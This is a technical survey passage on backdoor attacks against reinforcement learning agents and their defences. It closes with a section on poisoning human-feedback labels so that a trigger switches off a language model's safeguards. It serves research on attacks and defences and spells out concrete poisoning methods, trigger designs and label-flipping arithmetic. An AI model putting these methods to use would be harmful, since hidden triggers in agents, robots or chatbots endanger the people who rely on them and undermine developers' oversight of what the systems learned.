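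In the first, the trigger appears at the start of an episode. The target action pays 1 and ends the episode. The other action pays −1, but the agent then earns 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two actions are worth

target action: 1

other action: −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = −1 + 9 = 8

The agent therefore learns to ignore the trigger. The same happens whenever γ is above 2/3. (The paper puts the threshold at 1/2, because its calculation does not discount the first of the later rewards.) If the later rewards stay at 1, the attacker can solve this by raising c above 4.5, but with γ = 0.99, c would have to exceed 49.5. Any c that the attacker fixes in advance is too small in some environment.

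In the second environment, a large c can make the attack fail. Two routes lead to a goal worth 1, and one is a step longer. A clean agent takes the shorter route. If the trigger appears in a share β of the states and the agent earns c there for the target action, the extra step adds βc on average. The longer route becomes better when βc exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, this happens when c exceeds 2. The agent then takes the longer route even when it sees no trigger, so the attack is no longer stealthy. At these values, no fixed c would work in an environment that contained both situations.

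### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets replaces fixed rewards with dynamic reward poisoning, in which each false reward depends on what the agent can expect afterwards. The attack has five steps:

1. The agent completes an episode in the clean environment, which produces a record of its states, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker picks a random share β of the recorded steps and adds the trigger to their states.
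3. At each of these steps, the attacker replaces the reward with r_t = 1[a_t = a⁺] − γV(s_{t+1}). The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it did not.
4. The attacker corrects the reward one step earlier by adding γV(s_t) − γV(δ(s_t)).
5. The training algorithm updates the policy from the altered record.

The attacker does not know the values V and estimates each one as the discounted sum of the rewards that followed in the recorded episode. This is why the attacker waits until the episode is over.

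The first counterexample shows the effect of the third step. After the other action, the agent earns 1 per step, so the next state is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. The false reward for that action is 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9. The discounted later rewards add back 9, so the action is worth 0. The target action ends the episode, so it has no future value to cancel and is worth 1. Because the subtraction removes future rewards from the comparison, the target action has the higher value however bad its consequences are.

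The fourth step protects the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose the starting state is worth 9 without the trigger and only 1 with it. An action that led to the triggered state would then seem 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points worse than it is, and the agent might learn to avoid that action. Adding 7.2 to the preceding reward offsets this.

Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about this scheme. The first is that a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. The second is that a policy is optimal in the clean states under the false rewards if and only if it is optimal in the original environment. An agent that learns an optimal policy therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values. The theorems describe optimal policies, which a neural network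 may not reach with limited training.

In practice, the attacker can adjust the size of the first term and the strength of the cancellation. On Car Racing, a driving game, the attack success rate was 22 to 23 percent without the cancellation and 97 to 100 percent with it at full strength. On the Atari game Breakout, the rate was 100 percent either way.

### When the attacker intervenes

TrojDRL is an inner-loop attack. The attacker sits between the agent and the environment and must decide at each step whether to poison the current state. If it does, the agent sees the trigger before acting, and the attacker then changes the reward without knowing how the episode will end. SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack. The attacker edits the record of the episode after it ends and before the policy update, so the agent acts on clean states and the trigger appears only in the record.

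According to Rathbun and colleagues, both kinds of attacker need the same level of access to the training process, but the outer-loop attacker has more information. If the agent learns online, the attacker needs control over the victim's training system, for example through a compromised server. They concede that this looks like a strong assumption but point out that such breaches are common.

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, kept the inner loop but chose the moments more carefully. They define the attack value of a state as the loss from taking the target action there instead of the best one:

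attack value(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

Q\* is the set of Q-values of the best policy. The attacker first estimates them in a simulator of the environment, then poisons only states whose attack value is high compared with that of the states seen so far. In the main version, the attacker also overrides the agent's actions at the poisoned steps, alternately forcing the target action with a positive reward and an arbitrary action with a negative reward. The attacker also tunes the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the network's parameters in much the same direction as learning the game.

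On four Atari games, BadRL reached a success rate of 100 percent with poisoning rates of 0.002 to 0.003 percent. Showing the trigger in 0.5 to 4.9 percent of the states during play cut the agents' scores by 76 to 100 percent. In the same comparison, TrojDRL had a success rate of 99 percent on Pong but only 16 to 35 percent on the other three games.

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on a wider range of tasks. They trained all the agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured success by adding the trigger to every state of a clean episode and calculating how likely the agent was to take the target action.

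| Environment | Task | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Atari game | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | Atari game | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | Driving game | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | Simulated motorway driving | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | Robot navigation | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
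| Trade BTC | Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

Without the trigger, the SleeperNets agents earned at least 96.5 percent of a clean agent's return. On Car Racing, the TrojDRL agent earned only 26.6 percent, a drop its owner would probably notice. The attacker paused poisoning whenever the attack's success rate was 100 percent, so the actual poisoning rate could fall far below the maximum, to 0.001 percent on Breakout and 0.0006 percent on Trade BTC.

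The comparison favours SleeperNets because Rathbun and colleagues tested weaker versions of the other two attacks. Their version of TrojDRL could not override actions, and their version of BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of a tuned one. BadRL failed almost completely on Highway Merge for a different reason. Few states there have a high attack value, so the attacker rarely poisoned anything.

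Poisoning rates matter just as much when comparing results across papers. TrojDRL succeeded 27 percent of the time on Breakout in tests by Cui and colleagues, and 99.8 percent in tests by Rathbun and colleagues, who allowed about ten times as much poisoning.

### What happens when rewards have limits

The false rewards in SleeperNets can grow very large because they have to cancel everything the agent might earn later. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) show in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that this is a serious weakness. Rewards on Q\*bert normally lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values from about −5 to 6, which a simple range check would detect. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attack's effect.

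In a variant of the earlier example, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the target action ends the episode. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the target action's reward to at most 1 and lower the other action's reward to no less than 0. With γ = 0.9, the other action is still worth 9 because of the later rewards, while the target action is worth at most 1. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often doesn't help, because the agent just sees the episode end more often.

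Q-Incept, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose, also rewrites the recorded actions. After an episode, the attacker finds a step at which the agent acted well, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The record then shows the target action leading to the good outcome, although the agent never took it at that step. In the example, the target action appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, more than the other action's 9, even though every reward is within the limits.

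To find suitable steps, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's records to estimate Q-values. Where the agent took an especially good action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and assigns the highest reward seen so far. Where the agent took an especially bad action, the attacker keeps the action and assigns the lowest reward, which teaches the agent that ignoring the trigger leads to bad results. Rathbun and colleagues proved guarantees similar to those for SleeperNets, again for an idealised attacker who knows the true Q-values.

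They then compared the three attacks, keeping every false reward within the range of the genuine ones. For each environment, the table shows the success rates at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
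| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

On Highway Merge, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 100 percent to 1.5 percent, even though the attacker could now poison 20 times as many steps. Breakout remained easy for all three attacks, probably because standing still for a moment does the player little harm in that game. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the game, so the target action can do more harm.

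Most of Q-Incept's advantage comes from rewriting actions. When Rathbun and colleagues removed only this step, the attack's success rate on CAGE-2 dropped below 5 percent. Results also varied widely between training runs. On Pacman at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the average success rate was 60 percent with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so the attack seems to have worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others.

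Highway Merge remained the hardest target. Rathbun and colleagues suspect this is partly because its rewards are never negative, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and partly because a crash immediately ends the episode.

### Several backdoors in one agent

An attacker may want more than one trigger, such as one that makes a vehicle turn left and another that makes it brake. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first tested TrojDRL's fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six simple control tasks and found that no single value of c worked for all of them. A higher backdoor reward generally made the trigger more reliable but reduced the agent's normal performance.

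Their attack adjusts the reward during training. At first the attacker only watches, because the backdoor is easier to learn than the actual task and could keep the agent from learning the task. Once the agent has made some progress, the attacker begins to poison its records. The attacker also keeps running estimates of the agent's normal performance and the attack success rate, and raises the backdoor reward if the success rate lags behind. Later, if either measure falls too low, the attacker halves the range of possible rewards and moves the reward up or down accordingly, until the range shrinks to a single value.

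When actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor, the attacker also has to replace some recorded actions with the target action. An agent choosing among infinitely many forces would almost never pick the target by chance, so the attacker would have nothing to reward. Without these replacements, the attack's success rate on three simulated robot tasks fell from 89 to 42 percent.

Ma and colleagues tested 53 backdoor designs on 11 tasks. With one backdoor per agent, the average success rate was 85.0 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for TrojDRL's reward rule and 29.8 percent for BadRL's. With several backdoors per agent, the average fell to 67.7 percent. It fell only from 87 to 84 percent on the six simple control tasks, but from 76 to 31 percent in simulations with several interacting agents. Ma and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the agent having to learn more trigger-action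 pairs from the same amount of poisoning.

These figures compare only the rules for setting rewards, not the complete attacks, and they do not include SleeperNets or Q-Incept. With several backdoors, a cruder rule that always adds 10 to the reward for the target action came close to UNIDOOR, at 66.2 percent. However, it left the agents' normal performance at 83 percent of the reference level, compared with 96 percent for UNIDOOR. UNIDOOR can also raise the backdoor reward beyond the genuine range, so clipping would probably weaken it.

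Forcing an agent to repeat a single action can severely harm its performance. In a spacecraft-landing task, the agent's average score was 238 without the trigger. When the attacker kept activating a backdoor that fired the main engine, the score fell to −859 and every landing failed.

### Poisoning a recorded dataset

An attacker who supplies or alters the records for offline training needs no access to the training itself, but cannot watch the agent learn and may have no simulator for testing which actions do harm. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAFFLE* that low rewards in the dataset are a poor guide to harmful actions, because the records usually come from a reasonably good policy and even the worst of them may not contain a truly harmful action. Lowering the rewards of good actions makes the agent avoid them, but does not lead it to a particular bad one.

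The attacker trains a deliberately bad agent on the same dataset, using an ordinary offline learning algorithm with its objective reversed so that the agent learns to get as little reward as possible. On HalfCheetah, the best clean agent scored 4,706 and the bad one −374. The method works better offline than online because a fixed dataset already contains many different situations. An online agent with the reversed objective would make the robot fall over straight away, so it would never learn the worst actions for later in a run.

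The attacker then replaces a share of the records. In each one, the attacker adds the trigger to the state, changes the action to the one the bad agent would choose, and raises the reward to the 75th percentile of the genuine rewards, since a higher reward would look suspicious. The target action thus varies from state to state, and Gong and colleagues measure success by the drop in return rather than by how often the agent takes a particular action.

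BAFFLE was tested with nine offline algorithms on three simulated robots and a driving task, with 10 percent of the records poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed 3.4 percent worse on average than clean agents. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, performance fell by 63.2, 53.9 and 64.7 percent on the robot tasks and by 47.4 percent on the driving task. These percentages refer to a scale on which the bad agent scores 0 and the best clean agent 100. With the trigger, the average loss for each algorithm was between 44 and 65 percent.

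The trigger's timing made a large difference. An episode of the robot tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so a trigger that appears for one step in every 50 is present for 20 steps in total, the same as one that appears for 20 steps in a row. But the spread-out trigger reduced performance by only 13 to 28 percent, presumably because the robots could recover more easily from a single bad movement than from 20 in succession.

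A poisoning rate of 10 percent is far higher than in the online attacks. Some offline algorithms also partly resist the attack. CQL, for example, lowers its estimates for actions that the dataset does not support, which can cancel the high reward that the attacker has attached to an unusual action. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes three parts of the attack to counter this resistance while poisoning only 5 percent of the records.

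The first change concerns which records to poison. The attacker trains a substitute network on the clean dataset and ranks the records by

|r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

First, the attacker poisons the 5 percent of records that call for the largest corrections in the Q-learning formula, because these have the most influence on learning. Second, the trigger changes one sensor reading to a value that is normal in itself but does not fit the other readings. Third, the attacker changes the recorded action in small steps that lower its estimated Q-value. The resulting action is bad for the agent but similar enough to the genuine data that CQL does not penalize it much. As in Q-Incept, the record still shows the state that followed the original action.

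On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, agents trained with CQL and poisoned by either CS-GBA or BAFFLE had a return of about 3,400 without the trigger. When the trigger appeared every 10 steps, the return fell to 452 with CS-GBA and 1,336 with BAFFLE. When it appeared every 20 steps, neither attack did much harm, with returns of 3,166 and 3,234. The choice of which records to poison mattered most. When 5 percent of the records were chosen at random, the return with a trigger every 10 steps was 2,972.

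Raising the poisoning rate did not improve the backdoor. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an increase from 5 to 10 percent reduced the return without the trigger from 1,941 to 937, which defeats the aim of keeping the backdoor hidden. BAFFLE had a similar effect on Hopper, with a return of 951.

These numbers make CS-GBA's lead over BAFFLE look more certain than it is. With 20 triggered steps in a row on Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues measured a return of 1,791 for CS-GBA, their own attack, and 2,175 for BAFFLE. Gong and colleagues had measured 1,656 for BAFFLE with the same robot and learning algorithm. The two BAFFLE measurements differ by 519, which is more than the 384 between the two attacks in Zhao and colleagues' test.

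## How little access does such an attack need, and can the trigger be removed?

Most backdoor attacks on agents that learn online require control of the victim's training system. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) object in *Fox in the Henhouse* that anyone with that much access would hardly need a backdoor, since they could, for example, replace the finished agent. However, developers also depend on simulators, practice opponents and pretrained agents that they download from outsiders.

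### A simulator that never sees the rewards

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a simulator. Many robot simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo, only receive the agent's action and return the next state, while the victim's own code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore cannot see or change the rewards and does not know what task the agent will learn. Earlier attacks such as TrojDRL and SleeperNets would fail under these conditions.

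The new attack, called Daze, works by taking control away from the agent. In a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. What happens next depends on the agent's response:

- If the agent picks the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
- If the agent picks another action, the simulator ignores its choices for one or more steps and carries out random actions instead.

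The simulated physics stay correct, and the victim's code calculates true rewards for whatever happens. The agent loses reward because random actions usually achieve less than its own choices. If V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s when it acts freely, its options on seeing the trigger are worth

target action: V(s)

any other action: the average of Q(s, a′) over random actions a′

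The warehouse robot at the junction had Q-values of 1 for going left and 1.8 for going right. If it picks the target action when it sees the trigger, it gets to choose again, goes right and earns 1.8. If it picks anything else, it makes a random move and earns (1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.4 on average. The target action is therefore better by 0.4, whichever action the attacker has chosen. During training, the agent never experiences the consequences of that action when the trigger is present, but a real robot does carry it out.

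The argument assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. In a state where all actions are equally good, the two values above are the same and the agent has no incentive to choose the target action. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because an agent that has lost control usually soon reaches a state where random actions do harm. Under this assumption, they proved that an optimal agent in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves optimally for the original task. As with SleeperNets, the guarantee covers only optimal policies.

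The table shows success rates in simulation. The first three tasks have continuous actions, and an attempt counted as a success if every component of the action came within 0.2 of the target.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Daze | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 1% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% |
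| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 98.5% |

Daze's large lead on the robot tasks is weak evidence that it would beat the best possible rival, because SleeperNets and TrojDRL were designed for discrete actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous ones. On the Atari games, the rivals had full access to the rewards, apparently with no limit on the rewards' size. Clipping the rewards stops SleeperNets on Frogger, but it would not stop Daze, which does not falsify rewards.

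Without the trigger, the poisoned HalfCheetah agent earned 6 percent less reward than a clean one, while the poisoned Hopper and Reacher agents did slightly better than clean ones. The trigger in these three tasks was an extra number attached to the state, which an attacker could not physically place in front of a real robot. Rathbun and colleagues therefore built two more tasks, in which robots use images from a depth camera. In one, a wheeled robot must cross an intersection without hitting another robot. In the other, a robot with an arm must carry a ball to a table. In simulation, Daze succeeded 92.3 and 93.2 percent of the time in the two tasks.

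Rathbun and colleagues then ran the poisoned agents on real robots. When the trigger was in view, the first robot accelerated almost without turning and crashed. The second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. They believe these are the first backdoors in reinforcement learning to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. They report videos and speed recordings but no success rate, so the evidence shows that the attack can transfer to hardware but not how reliably.

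Developers may struggle to notice Daze during training because many simulators randomly vary conditions to prepare agents for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

Liu and colleagues give the attacker even less control. In their attack, SCAB (short for "supply-chain backdoor"), the victim trains an agent for a two-player game by letting it play against a downloaded opponent. The opponent makes only legal moves and sees only what any other player would see.

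The opponent normally plays to win, but now and then it makes a short, fixed sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. A separate network uses changes in the game to work out which moves the victim makes next. If they match the sequence the attacker wants, the opponent switches to a policy trained to lose quickly against any player. The victim's score rises, and its learning algorithm credits the moves that came before. Once the victim has gained a set amount of reward, the opponent plays to win again.

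Liu and colleagues tested SCAB on three Atari games with a 3 percent probability of starting the trigger. This figure excludes the moves on which the opponent then loses deliberately. They compared networks that receive only the ten most recent frames with networks that also have a memory of earlier ones. The table shows results for agents trained with PPO. The last two columns give the average score of the agents with memory, first without the trigger and then against an opponent that makes trigger moves 30 percent of the time.

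| Game | Success, no memory | Success, with memory | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |

SCAB's highest success rate, on Boxing, is not typical, but it comes close to the 93.6 percent of BackdooRL, an earlier attack in which the attacker builds the victim's policy directly. SCAB depends on the victim linking its moves to a later reward, which probably explains why memory makes such a difference. It also works better in games where each player's moves strongly affect the other's. The score on Boxing fell by 84 percent only when triggers were very frequent. It fell by 18 percent when the opponent spent 10 percent of its time on them.

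SCAB can also weaken the victim's normal play. On Pong, an agent without memory scored 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after the attack, even when no trigger appeared. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would not find this suspicious because training results vary anyway. The opponent may be easier to spot because it needs code that an ordinary neural network does not have, to track rewards and switch between policies. Someone who inspected the downloaded software might notice this code.

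### Robots with sensors the attacker cannot reach

In a simulation, the trigger may be able to change everything the agent observes, but a real robot often combines a camera with other sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. An attacker can place a printed patch on the floor but cannot control the LiDAR readings, so the agent sees the same patch with different readings each time and may not respond to it reliably.

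Huang and colleagues train the agent on a family of patches produced by an image generator, with random changes in size, brightness and contrast to imitate real viewing conditions. The attacker adds the patches to the 5 percent of training steps where the outcome differed most from the agent's prediction, because these steps influence learning most.

On the real robot, the attack succeeded in 83.5 percent of trials against an agent trained with PPO and 76.3 percent against one trained with a related algorithm, TRPO. Against the PPO agent, three other attacks succeeded less often, with BadRL at 57.0 percent, TrojDRL at 34.5 percent and SleeperNets at 21.3 percent. Without the patch, the poisoned robot reached its goal in 89.1 percent of trials, compared with 91.1 percent for a clean one. Replacing the family of patches with a single fixed one cut the attack's success rate to 43.4 percent.

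Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their algorithm adds an update to each round of training that pushes the agent directly towards the target behaviour. An attacker would need to control the training to run that update, so the work does little to answer the objection about access to training. The attack is more plausible for someone who trains an agent and then gives it away.

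*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on the boundary of data poisoning. One hides in a software component used for training, and the other edits the weights of an already trained agent.

### Filtering out the trigger

A user who has downloaded an agent may be unable to retrain it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing what the agent sees instead. The user first runs the agent in an environment known to contain no triggers and records the states. An observation may consist of thousands of pixels, but these usually vary together in far fewer ways. The user calculates the directions in which the recorded states vary most, which together form the "safe subspace". From then on, the user projects every observation onto this subspace before the agent sees it.

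If P is the projection, s the true state and f a trigger that lies entirely outside the safe subspace, then

P(s + f) = P(s) + P(f) = P(s)

Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, and the second is always 0 in clean play. A trigger changes (3, 0) to (3, 5), and the projection changes it back to (3, 0).

The projection also removes some genuine information. Bharti and colleagues proved that, compared with the best policy, the filtered agent loses at most

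(L / (1 − γ)²) × √(variance outside the safe subspace) + ε

L measures how sharply the policy can react to a small change in the observation, and ε shrinks as the user records more clean episodes. The guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, but an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 cannot earn a return above 100. The bound is then informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01.

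Bharti and colleagues tested the method on Breakout and Boxing, using agents with backdoors planted by reward poisoning. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. An attacker can choose a trigger that resembles normal variation in the game, and Vyas and colleagues cite two later studies in which such filtering failed against more sophisticated triggers. SCAB poses a similar problem because its trigger consists of legal moves, so there is no foreign pattern to filter out. The method also assumes a clean environment in which to record states, which a user whose only simulator is malicious, as in Daze, does not have.

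### Repairing the network

Other defences change the agent itself. SHINE (2024) reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent to ignore it. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also recovers the trigger, then removes the backdoor, which involves fine-tuning the network in a clean environment. Both methods need access to the network's parameters.

Vyas and colleagues tested the two defences against TrojDRL and their own weight-editing attack. The table shows the agents' average scores after repair. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

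| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | Weight editing | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | Weight editing | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences repaired the agents poisoned by TrojDRL and failed against weight editing. However, SHINE's good results need confirmation. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, could not reproduce its published performance on Atari games, despite using the official code and consulting SHINE's first author. If a backdoor comes from a tampered software component, retraining the agent with the same component plants the backdoor again, as Vyas and colleagues point out.

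Training the agent for longer against honest opponents did not remove SCAB. After 128,000 more steps on Surround, the trigger still worked 69.5 percent of the time, down from 83.2 percent. It reduced the agent's score from 9.4 to 3.1.

Activation-based detection looks for the backdoor in the activity of the network's artificial neurons. A trigger that resembles a normal observation may still produce unusual activity, which the defender can compare with activity recorded during clean play. This requires clean data and access to the network. The Bentham's Gaze blog post *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024) gives the heavy computation required by the safe-subspace method as one reason to look for alternatives. Vyas and colleagues consider neuron activations more promising than observations, but the defences they tested against weight editing were SHINE and BIRD, so their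 results do not show whether activation-based detection would have caught it.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender can also try to set off the backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves. It trains a probing opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. This opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender watches whether the agent fails. The pause is necessary because a triggered agent can take dozens of steps to fail.

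To repair the agent, Guo and colleagues replace the bad actions in recordings of these failures with ones that earn more reward. They then retrain the agent to imitate both the corrected recordings and recordings of normal play.

They tested the method on BackdooRL and two variants in four games, with 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents per game. The method found triggers in all the backdoored agents and none in the clean ones when they repeated the search from at least three random starting conditions. With only one starting condition, accuracy fell to about 80 percent in three of the games. The method relies on large drops in reward, so it might miss a backdoor that causes only slight or long-delayed harm.

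Plan2Cleanse replaces the probing opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in programs that play Go. The search tries different sequences of moves in a simulator and extends those that reduce the agent's reward most. It needs neither clean data nor access to the network's parameters. It can also search for a patch in an image by treating the position of the patch as a move.

Chen and colleagues gave each method up to 1,000 episodes per search and measured how often it found a working trigger. In the first two tasks, simulated robots race each other, with four legs in one task and two in the other. In the remaining tasks, an agent controls a mobile phone network, and the tasks differ in how reliably the backdoor responds to its trigger.

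| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid (two legs) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse does better with more time. Guo and colleagues reported about 80 percent on Humanoid after 3,000 episodes. On Ant, PolicyCleanse was barely better than random search, which suggests these backdoors are easy to set off by accident.

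Whenever the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several possible responses and replaces the agent's action with the most promising one, leaving the agent's network unchanged. On Humanoid, this raised the share of races won under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for PolicyCleanse. An agent without a backdoor won only 47.0 percent, so some of the gain probably comes from better planning rather than from disabling the trigger. On Ant, the agent won more races with PolicyCleanse (40.3 percent) than with Plan2Cleanse (31.3 percent).

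Chen and colleagues also compared defences against image triggers on two Atari games.

| Defence | Pong, with trigger | Pong, without | Breakout, with trigger | Breakout, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Safe subspace | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

With the trigger present, the safe subspace method did slightly better than Plan2Cleanse, but it needed 12,000 steps of clean data. Without the trigger, Plan2Cleanse didn't reduce the agent's performance because it left the agent's actions unchanged.

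However, planning takes time: each replaced action on Humanoid required about 2,000 simulated steps. In the phone network, 50 steps were enough, and the calculation took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can also miss rare triggers, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that an agent is clean. The search also requires a simulator the defender can trust, which a victim of Daze lacks.

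Two newer defences also work while the agent is in use. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors how likely the agent is to choose each action and suppresses actions that depart from its usual behaviour, without looking for the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues report better results than earlier defences for both single agents and groups of agents. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that operates at the level of individual steps.

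## Can poisoned human feedback corrupt a language model?

A program can calculate the reward in a game, but developers must use people's judgements to estimate how helpful or harmless a chatbot's answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers and the language model learns from their choices. Dishonest choices have the same effect as tampering with the reward signal in the attacks on other agents, so an attacker does not need access to that signal.

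### How a model learns from choices

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into four stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
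4. Reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, trains the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r of answers A and B into a probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

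Suppose 80 of 100 comparisons favour a careful answer A over a careless answer B. The scores fit these comparisons best when r(A) − r(B) = ln(80/20) = 1.39. If an attacker flips 40 of the labels that favour A, 40 comparisons favour A and 60 favour B. The difference becomes ln(40/60) = −0.41, and the fourth stage trains the language model to be careless.

An attacker who uses a trigger needs to flip far fewer labels. Suppose they add a trigger to the prompts in 10 of the 100 comparisons and flip those labels. If 8 of the 10 favoured A before the flip, 2 do afterwards, so the difference with the trigger is ln(2/8) = −1.39. The other 90 comparisons still favour A by 72 to 18, so the difference without the trigger stays at 1.39.

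Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The model gives answer y with probability π(y), and before DPO it did so with probability π_ref(y). The number β controls how much the labels can change the model. To fit a preference of four to one, training has to change the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 16 for β = 0.5 and about a million for β = 0.1.

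In both methods, developers may control the training program completely but still depend on outsiders for the labels. These include paid annotators, publishers of shared preference datasets and, on some services, users who rate answers. Dishonest labels are hard to spot because honest annotators often disagree. Harmful prompts do not raise suspicion either, since developers collect them to teach the model to refuse.

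### A trigger planted through feedback

Rando and Tramèr studied an attack in which an annotator adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The trigger is meant to switch off the model's safeguards for any request. They simulated the attack on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the harmless answer higher in 73 percent of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the training comparisons lowered this to 42.5 percent when the trigger was present, so the model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74 percent.

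The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor survived PPO only at a poisoning rate of about 5 percent, ten times the rate that had corrupted the reward model. One reason is that the attacker cannot choose the answers in the fourth stage, so the language model has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reinforce them. A rate of 3 percent was enough when PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or when the attacker targeted a single topic.

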